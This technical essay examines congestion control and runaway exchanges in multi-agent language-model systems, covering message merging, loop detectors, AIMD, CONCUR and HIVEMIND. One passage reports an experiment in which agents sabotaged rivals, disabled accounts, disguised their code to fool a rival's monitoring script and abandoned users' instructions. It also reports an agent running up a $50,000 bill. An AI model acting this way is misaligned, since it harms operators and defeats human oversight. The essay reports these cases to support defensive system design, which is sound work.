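OpenClaw, the agent software with the group limits described earlier, already manages its inboxes in this way. It waits for a half-second pause to group messages, and by default holds at most 20. Operators can set it to drop the oldest messages or reject the newest when the queue overflows, but by default it summarises the messages it drops. The documentation of openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw, describes the summary as a short bulleted list that goes into a later prompt. If the agent in the example handled messages one at a time, its inbox would reach the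 limit after ten minutes. From then on, about two messages a minute would reach it only as lines in a summary.

Ranking messages by content could catch an unlabelled warning. A small model that reads each new message without the agent's history might process 300 tokens instead of 100,000, but it can miss why a message is important. "The price column is now in cents" looks routine unless the reader knows that another agent is about to send out invoices. Ranking should therefore determine only the order in which the agent reads messages, so that a mistake delays a message rather than deleting it.

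### Merging similar messages

Messages that say nearly the same thing in different words are harder to combine. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, tested a method for teams in which agents speak once each per round, in a fixed order. Normally an agent sees only what its direct predecessors wrote, so information from further back reaches it through other agents' paraphrases, which can lose details at each step. MOC also shows the agent the original messages from two steps back, and merges similar messages to keep the input short:

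1. A small program converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every pair.
2. For the most similar pairs, a smaller language model writes five merged versions, each with a limit of 45% of the pair's combined length.
3. The system keeps the version whose embedding is closest to those of the two originals. This version takes the place of the later message, and the earlier one disappears.
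4. The process repeats until the number of messages is within a budget or no suitable pairs remain. With the settings used, the budget for 12 messages is eight, while four or fewer stay as they are.

With seven agents running the model Gemma 2 27B, average accuracy over six sets of questions rose by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on how densely the agents were connected. The largest gain was on algebra problems, from 69.7% to 74.4%. These gains come from both showing agents more messages and merging them, so we cannot conclude from them that merging alone is harmless.

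In a programming test with a team of 20 agents, merging cut the input by only about 9%, from 1.37 million tokens to 1.25 million. The ordinary method, which shows each agent fewer messages, used 1.34 million. In other settings, MOC used more input than the ordinary method, by 23% in one test with a larger model and by 40% in a programming test with sparser connections. The 40% does not include the tokens used for merging.

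Merging was also slow. It took about 80 seconds for one question with seven agents, and the agent in the inbox example could have handled 13 messages in that time. A faster model or fewer candidate versions would reduce the delay, but a harness should still remove exact duplicates first and merge only when the backlog is long. The experiment is also weak evidence about message storms, because the agents spoke in a fixed order and could not trigger extra replies.

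The main risk of merging is losing the one detail that mattered. Suppose one agent reports "Backup finished on servers 1 to 8" and another reports "Backup finished on servers 1 to 7, server 8 failed". A method like MOC would probably merge these messages early because their wording is so similar. The length limit forces the model to leave something out, and a version that omits the failure could still have an embedding close to both originals.

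A harness can reduce the risk by leaving warnings and instructions unmerged, and by storing the original messages and linking to them from the summary. The link helps only if the agent has reason to think something is missing, which it won't if the summary states only that the backup finished.

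## Detecting an exchange that has stopped being useful

A runaway exchange may never overload anything, and then it causes no loss, delay or congestion marks. The HurumoAI agents' 150 messages in two hours came to 1.25 a minute. Even by the earlier nine-day figures, the relay between Ash and Flux would have used about 5 tokens a minute, which a model writing 50 tokens a second produces in a tenth of a second. No queue grows at these rates, so agents that respond only to congestion signals would not slow down.

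Rate limits would do little to stop a runaway exchange that is already slow. A limit of one message a minute on HurumoAI's channel would have stretched the 150 messages from two hours to two and a half, and delayed useful conversations just as much. To stop a slow runaway exchange, a harness needs evidence that the exchange is no longer useful.

### A loop that a rate limit would catch

Some loops are fast enough for a rate limit to detect. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, reported one in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which Pogorelec (2026) covered in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) relays the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company had set an agent to sort out anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the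 agent kept attempting corrections. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up charges of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

The agent made over 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3 each. A limit of 60 calls a minute would have taken effect within 15 seconds. But if the limit had only delayed the excess calls, the agent could still have made 3,600 calls in an hour and spent about $12,000. Churchill therefore argues that the harness should check a spending ceiling before each paid call, and halt the agent and alert a person when the ceiling is reached. A ceiling of $100 would have stopped this agent after about 30 calls.

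The accounting agent was calling tools rather than messaging other agents, but the same ceiling would limit the damage from a runaway exchange at any speed. It would not detect the runaway exchange, because a job can run for days below its ceiling without doing anything useful, and useful jobs sometimes reach theirs.

### Four signs of a stalled exchange

**Repeated calls** are the easiest sign to check for. The harness can detect them without a language model by keeping a list of recent actions and looking for a recurring sequence, such as "search, read, ask the reviewer".

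**Similar messages** can reveal repetition in different words. The harness converts each message into an embedding and measures the angle between two of them. For embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

**Unchanged shared state** means the agents have talked without saving any work. To detect this, the harness can compute a fingerprint of the shared files before and after each round and compare the two. A fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the files' contents do.

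**Resource use relative to progress**, such as tokens per completed task, is the most direct measure. It is also the hardest to define, because someone has to decide what counts as progress.

A harness that serves one agent can compute part of each measure, but some patterns are visible only across the group.

| Sign | What one agent's harness can compute | What needs a view of the group |
|---|---|---|
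| Repeated calls | Whether its own agent repeats a sequence | Whether messages are travelling in a circle |
| Similar messages | Whether its agent repeats itself or its direct partner | Whether many agents are each saying the same thing once |
| Unchanged state | Whether the files it can read have changed | Whether a colleague has unsaved work in progress |
| Spending and progress | Its own tokens and completed tasks | The team's total spending and results |

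Suppose a planner agent messages a writer agent, the writer messages a checker, and the checker messages the planner again. Each agent's harness handles one incoming and one outgoing message each time around the loop. It may detect that its agent keeps sending the same thing, but not that the agent's own message led to the next one it received. If every reply carried a chain identifier alongside the hop counter, each harness could count how often the same chain had passed through it. This would give each agent some information about the group's exchange without a central monitor.

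Unproductive exchanges are harder to detect between agents with different owners, because the agents may keep no common record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes step repetition as a failure that requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. Two such agents could still ask each other the same questions every day, but neither owner's log would show both agents' work.

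A local check is enough for the writer and checker whose hourly timer kept them exchanging messages after their report was finished. If three checks in a row give the same answer, the report has not changed and no new task has been completed, the checker's harness could cancel the timer and wake the checker only when the report or task list changes. Over a weekend, this would cut the number of times a full history is read from about a hundred to six. However, the list of triggers has to be complete. If a client emails a correction that does not wake the checker, the error stays in the report.

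### How often agents fail to stop

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, annotated more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. The most common type was step repetition, at 15.7%, and not recognising when to stop accounted for 12.4% (summarised in Meiklejohn, 2026, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*). Stopping too early accounted for 6.2% (listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 2026). Agents therefore seem more prone to continue too long than to stop too soon, although a detector that stops them too readily would make early stops more common.

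These percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they do not mean that one run in six gets stuck repeating itself. Cemri and colleagues studied older models (GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama), and current models may be better at recognising when they have finished.

The rate also varies between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) manually examined failed runs of three systems and found that reaching the limit on rounds accounted for 17% of failures in AutoGen-Code, 5% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent. The samples may have been very small, since these percentages would fit as few as 29, 19 and 39 failures. An agent may also still be making progress when it reaches a limit.

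Repetition is a weak sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a rule that ended every run at the first repeated step would have stopped most of the successful ones. Going back over earlier steps may simply be part of investigating.

### Testing detectors of repetition

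George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to distinguish productive cycles, in which each pass makes progress towards the goal, from bad ones, in which the agent repeats actions without gaining anything. Their test application answered questions about the stock market, using a supervisor agent, a search agent and an agent that retrieved share prices. They gave it 525 questions under each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,575 runs. Of these, 57 contained a bad cycle, either because the application hit its step limit or an agent kept regenerating information it already had.

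They scored each detector by its precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and recall is the fraction of bad cycles that the detector finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything.

| Method | What it flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
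|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | A link between two steps that occurs unusually often | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Call sequence | A series of at least three steps that recurs unusually often | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similarity | Two related steps with nearly the same output | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Combined | A recurring call sequence, confirmed by similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The combined method found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. Call sequences alone found about as many cycles but raised over a hundred false alarms, so adding similarity mainly reduced false alarms. The study's abstract makes the improvement look larger than it is because it compares the combined method's score of 0.72 only with scores of 0.08 and 0.28, and leaves out the best single method, which scored 0.45.

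The combined method also classified 98% of all runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 96% correctly.

Many of the similarity method's false alarms came from tables of share prices. The tables for two companies had similar embeddings even when the prices were very different. An agent asked to compare two companies has to retrieve both tables, so the detector flagged calls that the question required. Agents that exchange test results or sensor readings could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

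These scores probably overstate real performance. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same runs they used for scoring, and all the runs came from one application. Some of the bad cycles had already hit the step limit, so an ordinary cap would have caught them without a detector. The study analysed complete runs, but a harness has to decide during the exchange, with less evidence.

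Precision would also fall if bad cycles were rarer. In this test, 3.6% of runs had one, and the combined method wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. If the detector otherwise performed the same, about seven in ten alarms would be false if one run in a hundred had a bad cycle, and over nine in ten would be false if one in a thousand did.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, later compared combined cycle detection with step counting on 660 runs of a customer-service agent. They measured how well each method ranked failed runs above successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cycle detection scored 0.67, and step counting scored 0.72.

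This was a difficult test for a cycle detector because in most of the failures the agent gave up early and had nothing to repeat. But it does show that detecting repetition is not enough to detect useless work in general. Step counts were also unreliable, scoring 0.77 on airline tasks but only 0.59 on retail tasks, so a team would need to learn the normal length of each kind of task.

### Measuring progress

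Asking another language model whether the agents are making progress may be unreliable. Naagarajan and Streif tried something similar by asking a model whether each customer-service run had succeeded. It judged 99% of the runs to be failures. When they ranked the runs by the model's confidence instead, the score was 0.43, no better than chance. Success depended on the final contents of a database, and an agent could end the conversation politely even if it hadn't made the right changes. A larger model, or one with access to the database, might do better, but the result is a reason to check the work itself where possible.

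Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the problem in teams that work through a shared store of findings. One agent writes a finding, another adds a follow-up, the first responds to that, and the exchange uses up tokens without approaching an answer. The guide recommends deciding in advance how the work will end:

- The team has a fixed time budget.
- Work stops after a set number of cycles without new findings.
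- A designated agent decides when the store contains a good enough answer.

A time budget works like any other cap. The rule about new findings comes closer to testing progress, but it depends on who decides what is new. In the example, both agents would probably count their follow-ups as findings. A designated agent can apply a stricter standard, and its role is much smaller than a central controller's because it does not have to assign work or carry everyone's messages. It can still misjudge, like the model that called nearly every run a failure.

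Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 show the difference between activity and progress. In one, 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws and discussed their findings on a forum, while a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and kept finding them at a roughly constant rate. The long exchange was therefore still useful, but a rising number of tokens per flaw would have been a good reason to stop.

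In the other experiment, teams of 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. The teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them, so counting proposals would have made them look very productive. Teams running newer models completed most of their proposals, but Anthropic still found the games hard to understand and did not think they ran at a speed suited to people. Even a count of accepted changes can therefore overstate progress if the product is poor.

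### Cases that confuse the detectors

A confirmation can repeat earlier words and still be necessary. Suppose one agent asks, "Should I delete the old customer table?" and another answers, "Yes, delete the old customer table." The two messages have almost identical embeddings, so a similarity rule might suppress the answer and leave the first agent waiting for permission. To prevent this, a harness could keep a list of open questions and let through the first answer to each. A second "yes" would then count as repetition.

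Long, productive debates can look even worse. Two agents trying to find out why a payment fails might take twelve rounds. In each round, one suggests a cause and the other tests it, and they rule out eleven causes before finding the fault in the last round. Until then, they repeat the same sequence of calls, discuss the same payment and change no files. The exchange would show three of the four signs that it should stop.

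The agents could make their progress visible by keeping a shared list of the causes they have ruled out, so that each round changes the shared state. But an agent can also change a file without achieving anything, as Ash's file-monitoring programs did. The fingerprint should therefore cover results and leave out logs and timestamps. An agent could still add trivial entries to the list, and a harness can't reliably detect that without judging their content.

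The opposite problem is a useless exchange whose wording keeps changing. At HurumoAI, the agents moved from dates to venues to the difficulty of hikes, so each message may not have resembled the last. A similarity threshold low enough to catch this would probably flag most conversations about a single topic. The better clue is that no person had asked for an offsite and the talk had produced no booking. After 20 messages without a task or a result, the harness could have asked Ratliff whether to continue. The exchange would have cost about $4 by then. The same rule would interrupt a useful brainstorming session, but asking a person does much less harm than ending the session automatically.

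Agents with incompatible instructions are the hardest case, because each may be making progress by its own measure. Anthropic had three copies of a model port the same Python program, each to a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents began to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs.

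Most of the signs would not reveal this conflict. Once a script is running, it can shut down a rival's program repeatedly without another model call, so the agent's list of calls shows nothing unusual. The shared state also keeps changing as one version replaces another. A harness could look for states that recur, such as Rust, TypeScript, Rust, TypeScript, instead of states that stay the same, but it would have to inspect the program itself. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version report that it was written in TypeScript, to fool a rival's monitoring script. Another, running Opus 4.8, chose random names for its scripts so that rivals could not find them by searching for a known name.

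A monitor reading the record from only one harness might see a series of successful installations. It would have to compare all three to see that each success undid another agent's. The agents themselves sometimes realized this. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

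A rate limit would only have slowed this conflict, since the agents' instructions would still have been incompatible. In many of the successful truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. In several trials with Mythos 5, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the loop, but the choice belonged to the people who had given the instructions. An alarm in such a case should therefore go to all of those people and show which instructions conflict.

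## Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

A sender that receives a congestion mark still needs a rule for how far to slow down and when to speed up again. The standard rule on the internet is additive increase, multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. A sender raises its rate by a fixed step when all is well and cuts it by a fixed fraction on a congestion signal. If x is the current rate, a is the step and b is a fraction between 0 and 1, the next rate is

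- x + a if there was no congestion signal
- b × x if there was one.

TCP applies this rule to its window, the amount of data it allows to be in transit at once. It typically adds one packet per round trip and halves the window after a loss.

### Why the rule leads to full use and equal shares

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) provides the main theoretical argument for AIMD. In its model, several senders share one link. At each step, the network sends them all the same one-bit signal indicating whether the link is overloaded. Each sender has access to this signal and its own rate, but not to the link's capacity, the number of other senders or their rates. A good rule for adjusting rates should bring their total close to the link's capacity and the individual rates close to one another.

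Suppose two agents share a channel that can carry 60 messages a minute. One sends 10 a minute and the other 50. At each step both raise their rates by 1, and when the total exceeds 60, both halve their rates.

| Moment | Quiet agent | Busy agent | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| One step later | 11 | 51 | 62 | 40 |
| After the first cut | 5.5 | 25.5 | 31 | 20 |
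| 15 steps later | 20.5 | 40.5 | 61 | 20 |
| After the second cut | 10.25 | 20.25 | 30.5 | 10 |
| 15 steps later | 25.25 | 35.25 | 60.5 | 10 |
| After the third cut | 12.6 | 17.6 | 30.25 | 5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates halves the gap. With each halving, the gap falls from 40 to 20, then to 10, then to 5, and so on. The total rate never settles, because the agents can find the limit only by exceeding it.

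If the agents instead subtracted a fixed amount, such as 5 each, the first cut would take them from 11 and 51 to 6 and 46. Five steps later they would be back at 11 and 51, and the cycle would repeat with the gap still at 40. If they raised and cut their rates by percentages, the busy agent would always send five times as much as the quiet one. Percentage increases combined with fixed cuts would widen the gap.

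Chiu and Jain prove a general version of this for linear rules, in which the new rate is a constant plus a multiple of the old one. If senders know only their own rates and the shared signal, the decrease must be multiplicative and the increase must include a fixed step. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest.

They measure fairness with the index

F = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)),

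which is 1 when all n rates are equal and 1/n when one sender has everything. The starting rates of 10 and 50 score 0.69. The score is 0.90 just before the second cut and 0.97 just before the third. The cuts themselves don't change it, because halving both rates preserves their ratio. The ratio improves while the rates are rising, since an extra message a minute is a larger proportion of a small rate than of a large one.

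Equalizing the agents' shares leaves some capacity unused. In the example, the agents use about three-quarters of the channel on average. If they cut their rates by an eighth instead of a half, the total would stay above 52, but it would take 16 cuts to bring the gap below 5. Chiu and Jain describe a related trade-off, in which a rule that reaches the target load faster also overshoots it by more.

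### When senders do not react together

The proof assumes that every sender receives the same signal and reacts before the next signal arrives. Chiu and Jain warn that they cannot guarantee equal shares if the timing of feedback differs greatly between senders. Such differences are likely among agents, because one may finish a turn in seconds while another works for several minutes.

Suppose in the example one agent raises its rate every minute and the other every five minutes, but both still halve their rates at the same time. The faster agent's rate rises by five messages a minute for each one the slower agent gains, so they settle into a cycle that peaks at 50 and 10. The rule now produces the same inequality it removed before. The harness can avoid this by raising rates based on elapsed time instead of the number of turns.

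A team could also use this effect deliberately. If a lead agent adds 3 at each step and its colleague adds 1, their rates will peak at 45 and 15. This may be better than equal shares when one agent has more to report.

Senders may also receive different signals. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, point out that a heavier sender is more likely to receive a congestion signal, and that real TCP connections do not converge to equal shares the way Chiu and Jain's model predicts. They also found that percentage increases combined with percentage cuts lead to fair shares when heavier senders receive more signals. They conclude that the model is not a sound basis for choosing the best rule.

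This difference could help agents. If only the busy agent received the first signal in the example, its rate would fall from 51 to 25.5 while the quiet agent stayed at 11, closing most of the gap. The age-based inbox rule described earlier would usually have this effect, because it marks the sender of the next message, and a busy sender has more messages in the queue.

### CONCUR: a window for running agents

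The most detailed test of AIMD with language-model agents applies it to the servers that run them. When a model processes a history, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them on the next call. This cache takes up scarce memory on the GPUs that run the model.

*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when many agents share this memory. An agent stops using its cached data while it pauses to use a tool. The server deletes the least recently used data first, so it may delete the paused agent's data to make room for others. If it does, the server has to process the agent's whole history again when the agent resumes, which can push out another paused agent's data.

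In a run with the model DeepSeek-V3, the server at first found nearly 90% of the context it needed in the cache. This proportion, called the hit rate, collapsed as the agents' histories grew, although the cache stayed 80 to 100% full. The hit rate stayed low for over 90% of the run. Recomputing deleted data took 49.1% of the total time, and running more agents while the hit rate was low reduced the server's output.

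The server was redoing work it had already done, much as networks in the 1980s carried duplicate packets. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports the same problem with a different model and server software, where the repeated work made individual requests take up to 7.14 times as long.

CONCUR places a controller between the agents and the server, and maps the parts of TCP onto the problem as follows.

| In a network | In CONCUR |
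|---|---|
| Link capacity | GPU memory for the cache |
| Window | Number of agents allowed to run at once |
| Packet loss | Deletion of cached data |
| Retransmission | Recomputation of that data |

Let W be the window, U the fraction of the cache in use and H the hit rate. At each update, the controller changes the window to

- W + 2 if U is below 0.2
- W × 0.5 if U is above 0.5 and H is below 0.2
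- W otherwise.

The controller cuts the window only when the cache is full and agents are failing to find their data in it, because a full cache alone is not a problem. Unlike plain AIMD, it also has a range in which the window stays the same, because admitting one agent with a long history can fill a lot of memory at once, and the controller should not cut the window after every such jump. When it does cut the window, it pauses agents between steps and keeps their state so they can continue later.

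Chen and colleagues compared CONCUR with ordinary server software, a fixed cap on simultaneous requests, and a system that moves data to the computer's main memory instead of deleting it. The table shows how many seconds each took to finish a batch and its speed-up over the ordinary software.

| Model, batch size and GPUs | No control | Fixed request cap | Main memory | CONCUR | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
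| Qwen3-32B, 256, 8 GPUs | 1,480 | 2,049 | 976 | 362 | 4.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 4 GPUs | 2,213 | 1,089 | 1,678 | 757 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 2 GPUs | 2,527 | 1,383 | 1,112 | 846 | 2.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16, 16 GPUs | 873 | 861 | 2,559 | 521 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32, 16 GPUs | 1,226 | 1,367 | 2,277 | 1,018 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 40, 16 GPUs | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,320 | 2,043 | 1.90 |

CONCUR was the fastest in every case. The request cap sometimes slowed the work because it limits calls without regard to which agent makes them. The server could delete an agent's data while that agent was waiting to call the model.

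Moving data to main memory kept the hit rate at 96% for the largest DeepSeek-V3 batch, compared with 73% under CONCUR and 35% without control. It was still slower than CONCUR because the transfers overloaded the connection between the two memories. The hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of goodput.

It is less clear why the gain was largest on eight GPUs. If CONCUR helps by relieving a memory shortage, we would expect the largest gain on two GPUs, where memory was scarcest.

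A fixed limit on the number of agents is simpler than an adaptive window, so Chen and colleagues also compared CONCUR with fixed limits of 30, 32, 64 and 128 on two GPUs. They report that CONCUR was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast. Agents' histories grow during a run, so a fixed limit that suits the start is too high later, and one that suits long histories wastes memory at the start. The comparison supports adapting the limit, although it covers only one model and one set-up.

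### How much the thresholds matter

The results depend heavily on the two thresholds for cache use. The next table shows how many seconds the Qwen3-32B batch took with different settings.

| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | 8 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 2 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 529 | 1,089 | 1,390 |
| **0.2** | **0.5** | **362** | **757** | **846** |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 386 | 775 | 945 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1,898 | 2,300 | 2,498 |
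| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,894 | 2,561 | 972 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 779 | 1,566 | 1,008 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,763 | 2,245 | 1,451 |
| No control | No control | 1,480 | 2,213 | 2,527 |

Changing the lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the time on eight GPUs from 362 seconds to 2,894, nearly twice as long as with no control. Cache use rarely fell below 10%, so the controller seldom added agents and left most of the server idle. On two GPUs, the same change added only 126 seconds. When the lower threshold was raised to 0.5, the controller instead kept adding agents when the cache was already well used.

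The same three of the six alternative settings were slower than no control on both four and eight GPUs, so an operator who guessed the thresholds could easily make the server slower. This weakens one of AIMD's original attractions. Chiu and Jain recommended rules that do not depend on system size, partly because people make mistakes when they set parameters by hand.

The chosen thresholds are the ones that worked best on the Qwen3-32B batch, so the speed-up of 4.09 partly reflects tuning. Chen and colleagues used the same thresholds for DeepSeek-V3 and report no separate tuning for it, so its speed-ups of 1.20 to 1.90 may better indicate what a new system would gain.

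### HIVEMIND: sharing a request limit

Agents that use a commercial model usually have no access to the server's cache, but they share their customer's limit on requests. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes starting 11 Claude Code agents at once with a single account. Three failed after connection errors, each having already used about 45,000 tokens. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, but they did not test this.

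Their system sends every request through a single proxy, a program between the agents and the provider. The proxy limits how many requests can be in progress at once. It raises the limit by 0.5 when the average response time is within a target, and halves it when responses are too slow or a request fails. It also tracks the provider's rate limits, gives each agent a token budget, puts urgent tasks first, and retries failed requests without involving the agent.

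HIVEMIND's rule could slow agents down too much because it halves the limit after every error. If two requests from the same burst fail, a limit of 5 falls to 1.25 and needs eight increases to recover. TCP, by contrast, reduces its window at most once per round trip in response to marks.

A language model's response time is also an ambiguous signal of congestion. The target for Anthropic's models is three seconds. If the measurement covers the whole response, a model that writes 50 tokens a second will exceed the target with any answer longer than 150 tokens, even when the provider has spare capacity.

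### Circuit breakers

HIVEMIND also has a circuit breaker, which stops traffic entirely when slowing down has not worked. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, the proxy rejects all new requests for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. Normal traffic resumes if the test succeeds; otherwise, the proxy goes back to rejecting requests.

Circuit breakers are named after the switch that cuts off the electricity when a circuit is overloaded. *Network Transport Circuit Breakers* (Fairhurst, 2017) recommends them as a last resort for internet traffic. They should act only when heavy congestion persists, for example over three measurements in a row, and on a timescale much longer than a round trip. Otherwise they may shut off senders that are already slowing down. With five requests running at a time and each taking two seconds, HIVEMIND's 20-request record would fill in eight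 seconds, which leaves the AIMD rule little time to work before the circuit breaker acts.

OpenClaw limits how many messages a pair of agents can exchange in a minute, much like a circuit breaker. This limit is very quick by Fairhurst's standard, since an agent can take longer than a minute to finish one turn. Fairhurst also warns that a sender may not be able to tell that a breaker has cut it off. An agent that can't tell might keep repeating its question or conclude that the other agent has nothing to add, so its harness should report the interruption.

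### What the HIVEMIND tests measured

Agyemang and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated agents that made a series of calls to a simulated provider. An agent failed permanently at its first unrecoverable error. The counts below follow from the paper's reported failure rates.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Failed without HIVEMIND | Failed with HIVEMIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
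| 5 | 50 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | None | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | None | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | None | 50 | 0 |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 20 | 2 |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 10 | 0 |

With ten or more agents, HIVEMIND cut the failure rate from 72–100% to 0–18%. The runs took longer because requests waited their turn, but far more agents finished their work. However, the simulation was harsher than the original incident. The 11-agent scenario replayed that incident and lost eight agents without HIVEMIND, whereas the real one lost three.

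To find out which parts mattered, they repeated the 11-agent scenario with some parts switched off.

| Configuration | Agents that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| No limit on simultaneous requests | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| No tracking of rate limits | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| No AIMD | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |
| No retries | 7 of 11 | 63.6% |
| Only a limit on simultaneous requests | 9 of 11 | 81.8% |

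Retrying mattered most, and limiting simultaneous requests did little by itself. Switching off AIMD lost one agent, but that difference is too small to mean much, because the same scenario with everything on lost two agents in the main test and none in this one.

The scenario also favours retries by design. It makes 13% of requests fail at random, however busy the provider is, so sending fewer requests cannot prevent these errors. An agent that makes eight calls has a 67% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.87⁸), and without retries a single error makes the agent fail. A fairer test of AIMD would use errors that become more frequent as the load rises.

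Retries can also cause a collapse, as they have on overloaded servers. HIVEMIND reduces this risk by sending retries through the same queue as other requests instead of letting each agent retry independently.

Agyemang and colleagues also ran ten agents on each of two real servers on local machines. The HIVEMIND proxy added less than three milliseconds of delay per request. No agents failed with or without it, so these tests don't show that it prevents failures.

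### Rationing computation is different from limiting messages

CONCUR and HIVEMIND are both central controllers that decide when an agent may use a model, and the agents do not limit themselves. Neither system directly affects what triggers an agent, so two agents that keep thanking each other can continue as long as their calls fit within the limit. CONCUR might even pause an agent with important work while those two carry on.

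A single controller also does not need AIMD's most distinctive property, which is that separate senders move towards equal shares without communicating. CONCUR has one window for the whole server. Chen and colleagues instead justify the halving by arguing that the work of recomputation grows with the square of the history's length, so the server should escape from overload quickly. This is a sensible reason, but the success of a single window provides little evidence about how twenty agents would behave if each adjusted its own window.

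No published experiment seems to have tested AIMD on the messages that language-model agents send one another. Several systems come close:

- *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) has separate programs adjust their own request rates to share one limit, without a coordinator. In emulations with real and synthetic traffic, this reduced refused requests by more than 90%. The programs were calling a service and did not trigger one another.
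- *Augmented Backpressure for Decentralized Management of Agentic Networks* (2026) uses the pressure of requests in each queue to choose where to send new ones. It spreads the load but does not limit how much agents write.
- *BANDMAS* (2026) divides messages into segments and selects which ones reach the recipient's model. It acts after the sender has already written the message, so it can save reading but not writing.
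- Song and Yuan (2026), in *AITP*, a draft protocol, specify a limit on simultaneous requests and a circuit breaker. This is a proposal, not an experiment.

Agent systems more often use fixed limits, which do not respond to load. *POIROT*, for example, caps each agent at eight model calls whether the team has three agents or twelve, so the larger team can make 96 calls instead of 24.

### What a per-agent message window would need

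The closest precedent for a message window comes from internet telephony, where servers can receive more messages than they can process. *Design Considerations for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Overload Control* (Hilt, Noel and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheme in which each sender counts the messages that a given recipient has not yet confirmed. When the count reaches the window size, the sender waits for that recipient to confirm a message before sending another.

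For agents, the harness could keep this count. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) explores letting a language model choose the TCP window, but an agent that chose the window for its own messages might need an extra model call for each adjustment. These calls would use more of the capacity the window is supposed to protect.

A window slows senders down even before any mark arrives. If an agent has a window of four and its colleague confirms messages after two minutes, it can send two a minute. If the colleague gets busier and takes eight minutes, the agent can send only one every two minutes. If the colleague stops confirming messages, the agent stops sending once four are unconfirmed.

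This works only if a confirmation means that the recipient has processed the message. Hilt and colleagues exclude a telephone server's early "trying" response because the server sends it before processing the request. The delivery receipt in Claude Code has the same weakness, since it shows only that the text reached a mailbox. The recipient's harness should confirm a message automatically at the end of the turn in which the agent read it.

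A message should count as confirmed once the recipient has read it, even if the recipient has not replied. Suppose two agents each have a window of one, and each asks the other a question. If only a reply counts as confirmation, the agents deadlock, because each has used up its window and cannot send the reply that would free the other. If reading counts, both questions are soon confirmed and both replies can go out.

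Hilt and colleagues advise against any limit on responses, because the server has already done the work and the sender will repeat its request if no response comes. Agents cannot follow this advice completely, since in a message storm the replies are the problem. One compromise is to exempt the first answer to each open question from the window and count every other reply against it.

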